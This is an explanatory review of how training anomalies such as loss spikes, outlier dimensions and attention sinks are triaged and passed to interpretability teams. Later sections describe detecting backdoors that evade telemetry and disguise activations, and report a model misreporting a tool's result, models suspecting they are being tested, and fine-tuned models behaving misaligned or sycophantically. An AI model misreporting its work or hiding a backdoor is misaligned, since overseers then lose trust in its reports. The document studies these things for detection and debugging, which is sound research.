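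Deleting the text but keeping the activations doesn't necessarily hide the text. In most current models, the vector that enters the first layer depends only on the token, so anyone with the weights can recover the token by comparing that vector with the vocabulary's embeddings. Per-token losses also reveal something about the text if the log includes the token numbers.

A safer record would contain the model and software versions, the batch size, the layer and coordinate of an extreme value, and a count of invalid numbers. Engineers could then look for public or artificial text that causes the same failure. But a failure that depends on one long, unusual conversation might be impossible to reproduce this way.

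Telemetry stripped of personal data still contains trade secrets. A table of the largest activation in each layer reveals how many layers the model has. A loss curve can reveal when a model's developers changed the training data. For example, K2-Horizon's average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 when the team changed the data mix and reset the optimizer.

Even someone with only logits could estimate the width of the residual stream, given enough complete sets of them. The output layer multiplies a residual-stream vector with *d* entries by a fixed matrix, so the logits from any number of prompts span at most *d* dimensions.

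### Access without the logs

Researchers can recreate some telemetry for open models. By the earlier estimate, using a released checkpoint to calculate the losses on one of K2-Horizon's largest batches would take about one GPU-hour. Doing this for all 15.1 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 GPU-hours, and most of the original losses still couldn't be recreated because the parameters that produced them no longer exist. A project can save these losses during training for little more than the cost of storage.

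The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic service, hosts open models so that researchers who can't run a large model themselves can still experiment on one. Researchers send code that can read or change the model's internal activations, and the service runs it and returns the results. A closed lab could offer the same kind of access to its own models without handing over the weights or any users' prompts.

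Labs could also run outside researchers' analysis code on their private logs and release only results that staff had checked. A researcher might ask how often the largest activation in each layer exceeded 10,000, and whether it was always in the same coordinate. The answer would reveal little about users, although the lab might still want to hide the number of layers.

The researcher would have to trust that the lab's logs were complete. This arrangement also works better for testing a known mechanism than for finding an unexpected one, because the researcher has to decide what to ask before seeing any of the data.

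## Sorting anomalies: from alert to tested explanation

A researcher with full access to a lab's logs would find far more anomalies than anyone could study closely, so the first job is triage: sorting them by likely cause and importance. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to find faults in its training software. At each stage, the system runs whichever test needs the fewest resources and could still reject the current hypothesis, and the same rule suits triage.

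| Step | What to do | What ends the inquiry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merge alerts that come from the same event | Somebody has already explained the event | Published for neighbouring training steps, synthesis for repeated ones |
| 2 | Check the hardware, kernels and data | Correcting a fault removes the anomaly | Published |
| 3 | Repeat with other seeds, precisions and software | The anomaly needs one particular program or number format | Published |
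| 4 | Reproduce it in a small model | Small models don't show it, and full-size tests cost too much | Published, except the stopping rule |
| 5 | Count the models, layers and tokens affected | The count is below a minimum chosen in advance | Published, except the minimum |
| 6 | Change the suspected cause and measure the effect | The effect is no larger than that of a random change | Published |
| 7 | Test whether a known mechanism explains it | Removing the known mechanism also removes the anomaly | Synthesis |

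The full order also combines work by engineers and interpretability researchers, who have each worked out only parts of it. An investigator can search the literature at the start, but properly testing a known mechanism requires the measurements and interventions from steps 5 and 6.

### Duplicates and faults

The episodes in *K2-Horizon* merge neighbouring steps, but not repeats of the same spike. For triage, the repeated spikes near step 199,540 count as one event. Later spikes near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520 came from different batches, so a researcher should link them to the first event but keep them separate until a test shows a common cause.

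Hardware is the next possible cause to check, because a faulty processor can give wrong results without reporting an error. This is called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy machine, and ran the same training on both. Their software always did the arithmetic in the same order, so any difference came from the hardware. During pre-training, the loss stayed similar on both machines while the weights drifted apart. During fine-tuning, some of the faulty machines produced loss spikes.

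Three of the 15 machines made no errors in the experiment on attention and MLP calculations, so passing one test doesn't clear a machine. A clean rerun on another machine proves that the first was faulty only if the software is deterministic, because otherwise rounding differences alone could have made the spike disappear.

Checks that use fewer resources can narrow the search. *SIGMA* (2025) compares each machine's readings with those of its peers. The readings should be similar because all the machines work in step. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulates hardware faults and proposes a lightweight detector for the parameter updates that lead to loss bumps or invalid numbers.

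Software faults can be just as hard to notice. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues checked five models on three training frameworks and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error and the loss kept falling. At least 16 of the silent problems were in training runs that had passed the checks on the whole run.

Two training runs had bugs that someone studying the models' internals could have spent months explaining. In the first, the software swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in all 32 experts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it loaded the model. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it then fell, and the run passed. In the second, BF16 weights were too coarse for the optimizer's small updates, so 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed at a step kept their old values.

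To catch such faults, Wen and colleagues run one training step and compare its gradient *g* with the gradient *g*_ref from an independent implementation:

*s* = ‖*g* − *g*_ref‖ / ‖*g*_ref‖

They measure two kinds of noise: the difference between two identical runs, and the difference between BF16 and FP32 in the reference. A component fails if *s* is more than four times the larger of the two. Steps with no known fault reached 3.44 times the noise, and the faulty steps that failed started at 4.35 times. The gap is narrow, so the threshold may need adjusting for other models.

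Reports from users also suggest checking ordinary causes first. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) classifies failures in open models and attributes 34.6% of crashes to incompatible software. Of the 239 cases in which a model ran but behaved incorrectly, it attributes 17.2% to faults in tokenizers and text processing.

### Repetition, small models and prevalence

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* illustrates step 3 well. Loss spikes appeared while training its chemistry models with several random orderings of the data, so one unlucky sequence of batches couldn't be the cause. Changing the precision made no difference. Smaller batches made the spikes appear earlier, and a much lower learning rate prevented them but raised the final loss. These results pointed towards the optimizer and architecture, and the developers found their remedy there.

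Repeating a large run with other seeds is expensive, but *PolyPythias* (2025) provides public models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes. If an anomaly is absent from all ten seeds, it could still occur in up to 26% of runs, with 95% confidence. An anomaly that appears in only one seed may still come from a real mechanism in that model. It deserves lower priority if the aim is to learn about transformers in general, but not if that model is the one people use.

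When researchers change the precision, they should check whether the underlying measurement changes as well as whether the failure goes away. Outlier dimensions ruin 8-bit inference but cause no trouble in FP32, even though the large values are present in both. In the FlashAttention-3 case, the huge attention scores disappeared when attention was computed in FP32, which showed that the cause was numerical.

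Once an anomaly has been reproduced at small scale, every later test takes less time and compute. Wen and colleagues describe an eight-machine run that stopped because it requested hundreds of gigabytes of memory at once. They reproduced the error on a single machine in about three minutes. They then found the operation responsible in the code, and their formula for its memory use matched all 16 logged requests exactly. But some anomalies appear only in large models or long runs, so failing to reproduce one at small scale isn't evidence against it.

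There is no accepted minimum for how common an anomaly must be. A researcher might require it to appear in at least two independently trained model families, but should choose the rule before counting.

### Interventions

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes measurement anomalies, which change only the recorded value, from mechanistic anomalies, which change the process that produces the value and so can also affect everything downstream. The paper is about causal systems in general, not language models, but the distinction is useful here. If a log records a huge activation, a researcher can replace the activation with an ordinary value and see whether later layers change. If they don't, the log may be wrong or the activation may not matter.

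The intervention should resemble the original failure. Clark and colleagues' gradient test made only small changes to attention, so it did not reveal the collapse that occurred when window attention removed the first tokens.

### The privileged-basis study

Anthropic's investigation of outlier dimensions shows how to rule out possible explanations for an anomaly. According to the company's theory of transformers, no coordinate of the residual stream should be special. Rotating the stream, as is done in quantization, and adjusting the weight matrices to match leaves the model's output unchanged, so a large feature should be spread over many coordinates. Dettmers had found, however, that large values were concentrated in a few fixed coordinates, which means that the stream has a "privileged basis".

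Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause of this anomaly in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They first confirmed that a model with 200 million parameters had it too. Using Dettmers's threshold of 6 on about 131,000 tokens, they found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer were outliers.

Because any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. For the entries *x*ᵢ of one token's vector, with mean μ,

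kurtosis = mean of (*x*ᵢ − μ)⁴ / (mean of (*x*ᵢ − μ)²)²

If features point in random directions, the entries should look like samples from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with one entry of 60 and 1,279 entries of 1 or −1, in roughly equal numbers, has a kurtosis of about 700. After a random rotation, its entries have a typical size of about 2 and a kurtosis of about 3. In the real model, kurtosis was far above 3 and fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

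Elhage and colleagues then tested the possible causes:

| Test | Result | What it rules out or suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replace LayerNorm, the model's normalization, with a version that treats all coordinates alike | Same performance, and outliers at least as extreme | LayerNorm isn't the cause |
| Rotate the trained model's residual stream | A tiny change in loss, smaller than the difference between random seeds | Rounding in the forward pass isn't the cause |
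| Train with one fixed rotation between the stream and all the modules | Kurtosis of 3 in the stream, but as high as before in the coordinates that the modules use | The outliers come from the modules' coordinates, not from how the stream stores numbers |
| Train with a different rotation at every module | Kurtosis of 3 in the stream and only slightly higher inside the modules | Large outliers develop when modules share coordinates |

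The rotation tests addressed a proposal that models keep large and small features in separate coordinates to avoid rounding errors. If that were true, mixing the coordinates should have made the models worse, but both models trained with rotations performed as well as the original.

The main remaining explanation was Adam, because it rescales each parameter's update separately, which makes the coordinates of the weights special. Elhage and colleagues attributed the anomaly to Adam only provisionally, because they hadn't trained a model without it and might have missed another cause.

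Two researchers later did this with a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which was practical only because the model was small.

Matching the loss was important. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared optimizers in larger models and measured a kurtosis of about 3 with SGD, 140 with Adam, and 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales each parameter's update. But the SGD model also predicted text worst, and *LLM.int8()* had found that outliers increase as models get better at prediction. The SGD model might have lacked outliers simply because it hadn't learned enough.

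Kaul and colleagues' optimizer, OrthoAdam, largely avoids this problem. It rotates the gradients before calculating Adam's running averages, so the averages no longer line up with the model's coordinates. Together with a changed softmax, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. With both changes, storing the weights in 4 bits raised perplexity by 0.3 instead of 3,565.

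They also checked whether attention sinks explained the outliers, which is step 7 of the procedure. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%, but the outliers remained, so the two anomalies need separate explanations.

*S2D* (2026) cites further evidence that making Adam less adaptive reduces outliers, and concludes that their extreme size is mostly an artifact of optimization. The kurtosis results don't support a conclusion that strong, because a model could have a very large feature at an angle to the coordinates and still have a kurtosis of 3. They explain why the large values occupy single coordinates, but don't show whether the model needs something large in the stream, so Qiu and colleagues' theory that outliers rescale other features could still be correct.

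Once an anomaly has a likely cause, researchers can test whether the same cause explains others. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) does this for a model whose 4-bit version suddenly deteriorated late in training. If Adam's outliers were responsible, kurtosis should have risen at the same time. Across 16 checkpoints, the excess kurtosis of the weights rose from 1.2 to 27.9 in the first two phases of training, then declined in the third, when the 4-bit version collapsed. The paper says this refutes the outlier explanation, but it measured weights, while the explanation concerns activations. Measuring activations at the same checkpoints would be a more direct test.

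### The base-rate problem

Even a good automatic screen will mostly produce false alarms if hidden mechanisms are rare. Let π be the share of anomalies that hide a mechanism. Sensitivity is the share of these that the screen flags, and specificity is the share of the others that it correctly ignores. The share of flags that are real is then

sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

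The following figures are hypothetical, apart from the 977 spike episodes in *K2-Horizon*. In every row, the screen has a sensitivity of 90%.

| Episodes that hide a mechanism | Specificity | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 8.8 | 48.4 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.9 | 48.8 | 2% |
| 1% | 99% | 8.8 | 9.7 | 48% |
| 1% | 95%, applied twice | 7.9 | 2.4 | 77% |

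In the first row, a researcher would investigate 57 episodes to find about nine mechanisms. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same work would yield about one.

The last row assumes that a second screen of the same quality makes its mistakes independently of the first, so it is better to use different kinds of evidence for the two screens. A hardware check and a test with other seeds are unlikely to be wrong about the same spikes, but two detectors that use the same loss curve may well be.

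### Automated reading of logs

Language models could do some of the first sorting. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026) is the most thorough test so far of how well they read training logs. It uses 682 public runs: 150 each from pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 that individual users had uploaded to Hugging Face. Forecasters saw the start of each run, its settings, a description and parts of the code, and they predicted eight later points on the curve.

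The researchers scored each forecast against a baseline that repeats the last observed value. A skill score of 0 means no improvement over the baseline, and 1 means a perfect forecast.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Users' uploads | 0.31 | 0.07 |

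Sparse logging explains much of the poor performance on users' uploads. The uploaded logs had about 7 measurements in each 2% of a run, while the curated logs had 59. When the researchers thinned the curated logs to match and added similar noise, even the best smooth curve fitted in hindsight got worse by nearly as much as the gap between the two groups.

Forecasts of what a normal run would have done next could help with triage. Adding the complete curves of three similar runs to the prompt reduced one model's error by 39%. Letting models work as agents, with access to the files and a programming environment, changed their skill by at most 0.11 and cost 2 to 18 times as much. A team that wants to automate log reading should therefore keep its old runs, with their settings and code, before paying for more elaborate agents.

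Predicting failures was much harder. The researchers mixed 100 runs that later failed with 200 similar healthy ones. When a failure was 2% of the training budget away, the best language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When monitors were allowed false alarms on one healthy run in five, the best caught 41% of failures, excluding a rule based on the same measurement that defined many of those failures. If one run in ten fails, only about 19% of such a monitor's alarms would be correct.

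The benchmark didn't test whether models can tell a hardware fault from a learned mechanism, which triage requires. The researchers suggest that gradients, outputs, data and checkpoints may give better warnings, since the loss curve alone contains so little information about failures.

### AI agents as investigators

Agents that investigate causes have made more progress on software faults. In Wen and colleagues' system, a coding agent chooses which tests to run but can't change the rules for passing them. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a person confirms it. This process found a cause for all 61 problems and traced 50 of them to the code. *SIGMA* also uses several agents. One writes detection rules in Python, and the others help improve them.

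Other agents study model internals. Barez and colleagues describe systems that can choose among probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other interpretability methods. One example is InterpAgent, from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). It proposes an explanation of a feature, tests and revises the explanation, and records every test. It can also intervene on the feature to see how the model's output changes.

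It is hard to know how far to trust an agent's explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested an agent that designs its own experiments on the components of known circuits. The agent's explanations seemed to agree with those of human experts, but on closer examination the paper found problems with using such agreement as a test. One general risk is that an agent has read the published explanation. A new engineering anomaly would avoid that risk, but there would be no known answer to check the agent against, so the evidence would have to come from its interventions.

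No published agent appears to take an anomaly from an engineering alert to a tested mechanism. Wen and colleagues' procedure suggests how the two kinds of agent could be combined. When their agent has no hypothesis left that a single job can test, a person decides what to do next. If every test for a software fault has found none, the anomaly would be a good one to pass to an interpretability agent.

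### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection, a separate line of research, looks for unusual processing inside a model without first explaining it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, proposed this approach in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model might predict an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The method is meant to detect whether the usual explanation for the prediction still applies.

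Searching for unusual inputs can miss abnormal processing, because a model may process an ordinary input abnormally. It can also flag strange inputs that the model processes normally. Mining telemetry can miss abnormal processing too, because the output may be correct and every engineering measurement normal.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on two models. They trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions, then had to recognize the faulty rule on hard questions with new names. No detector worked well on every model and task. One of the best detectors ranked a faulty case above a normal one 94% of the time on average in Mistral 7B, but only 79% in Llama 3.1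 8B.

Detection was usually easier in earlier tests, which had used only two names, probably because the detectors had learned to recognize the names themselves. Other screens that seem to work well may have a similar flaw. Johnston and colleagues also found that the scores of two different detectors had a correlation of 0.97, so using both would add little compared with a second independent screen.

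Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid looking at activations, which an attacker can disguise. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect a small set of trusted examples that the model processes normally.
2. Make many small random changes to the model's weights, staying close to the original values.
3. After each change, measure the loss on the trusted examples and on the model's original answer to the new input.
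4. Calculate how closely the losses rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that the new answer depends on a different mechanism.

The main tests used backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. In language models, the method ranked a triggered input as more anomalous than a normal one at least 98% of the time, even when the attacker had disguised the activations. It also gave promising early results on other unusual inputs to image models. But planted backdoors are more clear-cut than anomalies likely to arise by accident, and even a detector this accurate can produce mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare enough.

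Lyons Keenan and colleagues see detection as a first step, before using interpretability methods to examine what the detector flagged. The approach might also help sort telemetry. For example, a researcher could use ordinary passages containing "Command" as the trusted set and test whether the model processes the "Commandery" passage differently. The method needs the model's weights and some examples, but not its training logs.

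### Mechanisms that leave no trace

A mechanism that never disturbs a model's loss, precision or speed won't trigger a telemetry alert. Most of what a model learns is probably like this. For example, an attention head that links verbs to their objects can work throughout training and deployment without producing an extreme value.

Averaging makes rare mechanisms especially easy to miss. If a model learns something that lowers the loss by 0.1 nats on one token in 10,000, the change in average loss is about 1,200 times smaller than a typical fluctuation in the largest K2-Horizon model's average loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method analyzes loss in finer detail than the average, but it can detect a mechanism only if the mechanism changes the loss on some tokens in the sample.

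Behaviour can also change without a visible sign in the loss. The largest K2-Horizon model, like the 3.7B model, had brief, sharp drops in its test scores, in this case on reasoning and programming. The team saw them only because it ran benchmarks regularly.

A hidden backdoor is the most worrying case. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it must depend mostly on weight directions that don't affect the loss on normal inputs, because otherwise standard tests would probably expose it. The same property would keep it out of the training logs. If the trigger never appears while engineers are measuring, better logging won't help, so researchers have to look for the behaviour or compare the model's processing with trusted examples.

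## Why engineering findings seldom reach interpretability teams

Even an anomaly that leaves a clear trace helps interpretability only if it reaches people who study model internals. This seems to happen rarely, though nobody appears to have counted. The two most famous anomalies did reach them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers published their study of outlier dimensions the year after *LLM.int8()* came out, and attention sinks became a research topic of their own after StreamingLLM. Less famous anomalies seem to have no regular route to these researchers.

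### How labs divide the work

Most of the public evidence is about Anthropic, which lists Interpretability, Alignment and Engineering separately on its website. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (June 2024) reported that the interpretability team had 18 people. It called the borders between teams "porous" but singled out Alignment as an especially close collaborator. Nick Joseph, the company's head of training, managed more than 40 people when the podcast 80,000 Hours interviewed him two weeks earlier.

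Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* lists Alignment Science and Societal Impacts as examples of teams that the interpretability team often works with. It mentions one project with the Pretraining team, Interpretability Architectures. It doesn't mention the people who serve the models, although its list of partners isn't meant to be complete.

For OpenAI, the fullest account is *Reflections on OpenAI*, a July 2025 post by an engineer who had just left after about a year. It describes research, product and sales groups that work on very different time horizons. But the engineer helped build Codex, a coding agent, and doesn't discuss interpretability.

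This evidence is limited. It shows which teams are supposed to work together but not what they tell each other, and companies that are recruiting have a reason to make collaboration sound easy.

The division between teams may also matter less than it seems, because engineers sometimes explain the anomalies they find. Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba developed both gated attention and the theory that outliers rescale other features. Interpretability researchers elsewhere still had to learn about that theory, however.

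### Working fixes and deadlines

Once a patch works, engineers have little reason to keep looking for the cause. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V4 models with two fixes it couldn't fully explain. Christian Debes, who heads data analytics and AI at the firm SPRYFOX, describes the same habit outside AI labs in Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* (2026). When a model is confidently wrong, he says, most teams log the error, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on, because the model works 98% of the time and they are under pressure to ship.

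Whether anyone investigates an anomaly may depend on how much the patch slows training. Computing attention in FP32 would have prevented the FlashAttention-3 failure but slowed training considerably, so researchers had a good reason to find the exact fault and fix it with less slowdown. Clamping a value barely slows training, so researchers have no such reason to look further. If this pattern is general, the anomalies whose patches slow training least are the least likely to be explained, however interesting they are.

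Deadlines make this worse. According to *Reflections on OpenAI*, a team built and launched Codex in seven weeks, often working until midnight. The post compares a large training run to a giant distributed system, with strange edge cases that staff have to debug. In K2-Horizon's largest run, software restarted training after bad spikes, so an engineer didn't always need to look at them. Still, none of these accounts describes an engineer who wanted to pass on an anomaly and ran out of time.

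### Secrecy inside the lab

Secrecy could keep findings from other teams as well as from outsiders. *Reflections on OpenAI* describes several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and an engineer who couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. But it also describes one large shared code repository and fluid teams. When the Codex group needed help from ChatGPT engineers, two joined the next day.

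Researchers at Anthropic who used interpretability methods on Claude Opus 4.6 had access to unreleased versions of the model and to its training data, so secrecy didn't prevent that work. Secrecy is the least well supported of the possible causes.

### Research tools and production software

The technical obstacle is much better documented. Production software is fast partly because it doesn't store the values that interpretability researchers need. FlashAttention, for instance, never stores the full matrix of attention weights. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) reports that vLLM doesn't let users read or change important internal states, and presents a plug-in that does. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) calls existing methods "largely incompatible" with realistic multi-GPU inference for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

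Researchers can avoid the problem by running the model in slower, simpler code, but the anomaly may then disappear. The bug that made Claude drop its most probable token appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. If a fault depends on one kernel or batch size, researchers have to observe it in the software that produced it.

Several systems released in 2026 try to make this possible. The method in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* records activations from selected layers during normal generation and decodes them afterwards. In a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 entries, recording one 16-bit vector per layer for 1,000 tokens takes about 1.3 GB. That is manageable for a single answer, but recording every request would quickly become impractical.

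*OrigaMI* (2026) compiles interpretability programs into the optimized code that the serving engine runs, and can switch them on or off while the engine is running. It includes a kernel that exposes attention scores and keeps the speed of an ordinary fused kernel, which combines several operations into one. The developers of these systems benefit from describing the gap as large, and labs have private tools. Anthropic, for example, mentions in a job advertisement a tool called Garcon that gives researchers easy access to a model's internals. Even so, this obstacle is shrinking quickly.

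### Different vocabularies

Engineers and interpretability researchers often use different names for the same thing. Dettmers called the large coordinates of the hidden state "emergent features", Anthropic's team studied them as evidence of a "privileged basis", and Qiu and colleagues called them "residual sinks". The word "feature" is particularly confusing because Dettmers used it for a single coordinate, while in dictionary learning it usually means a direction that can involve every coordinate. A researcher who searched for one of these terms could easily miss work that used another.

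Researchers who use the same term may not mean the same mechanism. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, sorts explanations of attention sinks into four main groups, which it treats as complementary: the no-op theory, outlier circuits, a built-in attention bias, and a fixed reference point in the geometry of attention.

The two groups also study different models. Sharkey and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the vast majority of mechanistic research had covered convolutional image networks, BERT-like text models and GPT-like text models. DeepSeek's unexplained outliers appeared in mixture-of-experts layers, which the standard small GPT models don't have.

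Few people can connect engineering findings to interpretability on their own. In Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025), Joseph says very few people understand everything from how a model learns down to how bytes move between machines.

### Printers and prestige

To test how much the presentation of a finding matters, Dettmers prepared two pitches for *LLM.int8()* at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. One was about quantization methods that make large models accessible without making them worse, and the other was about outliers that emerge in transformers and change how they work.

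Dettmers concluded that "quantization research is like printers" because nobody cares about printers or likes them, but everybody is happy when they work. The test was informal, and he doesn't report how many people heard each pitch or how they responded. But his remark suggests that people valued the tool without being curious about it.

His blog post also shows how a finding can get lost before anyone hears about it. He left many observations about the outliers out of the paper because they were too hard to verify robustly. That was a reasonable standard for a paper, but it meant many of his hints about mechanisms appeared only in the post, which he described as more speculative.

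Research culture can reinforce the problem. *Reflections on OpenAI* says that most research at the company starts when a problem catches a researcher's interest, and that work considered "boring or 'solved'" probably won't get done. Researchers can easily see a stability patch as both.

### Are teams right to pass over these findings?

Interpretability teams have good reasons to ignore most engineering anomalies. Many are only bugs or rounding errors. All 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found were in training software, and the failures in FlashAttention came from low-precision arithmetic. Even under the more favourable assumptions in the earlier base-rate example, a researcher would have to investigate 57 loss spikes to find about nine mechanisms. At a week each, this would take one person more than a year, which is a large commitment for a team of 18.

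Engineering findings may also have little bearing on the most important safety questions. Anthropic said in 2024 that its interpretability team planned its research around the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires the company to meet certain safety milestones before it develops or deploys more capable models. For that purpose, knowing whether a model is deceiving its users matters more than knowing why one layer needs 16-bit precision.

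Interpretability teams have reason to pay attention to engineering findings because a few unexplained mechanisms are large enough to distort the tools used to answer those safety questions. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured this in vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Some image tokens were attention sinks, so they ranked above the part of the image that the question was about.

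The researchers removed these sinks from the attention map by editing their keys. In the four models with full attention and visual sinks, the share of the question's attention going to a sink in the text rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. The relevant part of the image received no more attention, but it now ranked first among the image tokens. An attention map of the original model would therefore have highlighted the wrong part of the image.

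However, removing the sinks left these models' outputs almost unchanged. Forcing the freed attention onto the image raised attention to the target by up to 2.6 times but didn't improve accuracy. This also supports the objection, since the sinks affected how readable the map was much more than they affected the model's output. Google's Gemma-4 was an exception. Removing its sinks changed the output, with a KL divergence of up to 0.53, and didn't clean up the map.

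An attention map also can't show what a sink does. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes no-op sinks from broadcast sinks, which send much the same update to many tokens. Both appear as a vertical stripe on the map. In the earlier example of a head with nothing to fetch, the first token's value vector was (0.02, −0.01) and the output was (0.05, 0.01). If that value vector were (2, 1), the attention weights would be the same but the output would be (1.97, 0.99).

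Feature dictionaries have a similar problem with massive activations because they learn by minimizing squared error. If a 4,096-entry vector has one entry of 1,000 and the rest are 1, the large entry accounts for 99.6% of the squared length. A dictionary could reproduce only that entry and score almost perfectly on this measure. If the vector belongs to the first token of a 1,000-token text, and every other token's entries are all 1, that one vector accounts for about 20% of the text's total squared length. Researchers can give tokens equal weight by rescaling every vector to the same length, but the large entry still dominates its own vector.

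Those figures come from a made-up vector, and measurements on real models are harder to interpret. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to use sparse attention. The share of attention going to the start token fell to about zero from layer 5 onwards, whereas it stayed high in the original. It also took far fewer heads to explain how the sparse models copy text. But the training removed many other connections as well, so the simpler circuits aren't necessarily due to the loss of the attention sinks.

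The reply therefore justifies handing over only some anomalies. A reasonable rule would be to pass on any anomaly that accounts for a large share of something interpretability tools measure, such as attention weight, activation size or gradients. Attention sinks and activation outliers would clearly qualify, but most loss spikes wouldn't.

### Handovers that worked

There is good evidence that interpretability can help people debug production models. In 2026, Anthropic used it to find out why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the first part of the investigation:

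1. Researchers used an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words. In one case it described the user's message as probably translated from Russian, before the text contained any direct clue.
2. A dictionary feature for Russia became active at an equally early point.
3. In five conversations, each with a different language, the model represented that language long before it started writing in it.

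Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report why a model answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when they changed the word to "champagne". Their explanations of the model's activations led them to check the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while the answers were left in the original language. Comparing the languages of prompts and answers might have found the same examples without interpretability, but the researchers first needed a reason to check.

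In a second case from the system card, Claude sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In one test, the tool gave 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but Claude reported that it had returned 491, the correct answer. A graph of the causal links between features showed that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's. The substitution therefore didn't seem to begin as a deception. But features related to deception became active just after the model wrote the wrong report, which suggests that it then detected the discrepancy.

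Anthropic also used dictionary features as telemetry. During training, it monitored features related to being tested, and one class of them was active for genuine reasons in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement-learning transcripts. From these transcripts, researchers identified several kinds of training environment that made the model suspect a test.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe working with OpenAI's interpretability team on two faulty models. One was trained on inaccurate health information and behaved badly more generally, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. They compared good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference. By this estimate, the same feature, associated with provocative language, contributed most in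 both cases. Strengthening it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%.

These investigations all began with strange behaviour or with concepts that researchers had chosen to monitor. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's search for unknown failures, which also starts from behaviour, specifically how people respond to the model. None of them began with a loss spike, an error map or a stability patch.

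Researchers have also long hoped for that kind of help. On the podcast AXRP (2023), host Daniel Filan imagined that interpretability researchers would learn which structures commonly form in networks, so that engineers could recognize when one had caused a strange change in the loss. The study of outlier dimensions is still one of the few cases in which an interpretability team investigated an engineering anomaly.

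### What could make handovers more common

| Remedy | Obstacle it addresses | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required note on why each patch works | A working fix ends the inquiry | Google's code comment on z-loss | Engineers may write down a plausible guess |
| A shared anomaly register | Different names for the same thing | Marin's public issues | Bugs could fill most of it |
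| Interpretability researchers in training teams | Secrecy and missing context | Anthropic's project with its Pretraining team | It takes people away from a small team |
| Publication of failed runs | Outsiders never see the anomaly | Marin's records and LLM360's post-spike checkpoints | Closed labs have little reason to take part |

The note is the best place to start, because an engineer could write one in less than an hour. It should give the symptom, the quantity that the patch limits, the last checkpoint before the failure, and whether anyone has tested the explanation. "Cause unknown" should be an acceptable answer, since an interpretability researcher would need a list of unexplained patches. Google's comment about z-loss shows how useful such a note can be. A prominent note might also have prompted someone to port the optional fix in FlashAttention-2 to FlashAttention-3.

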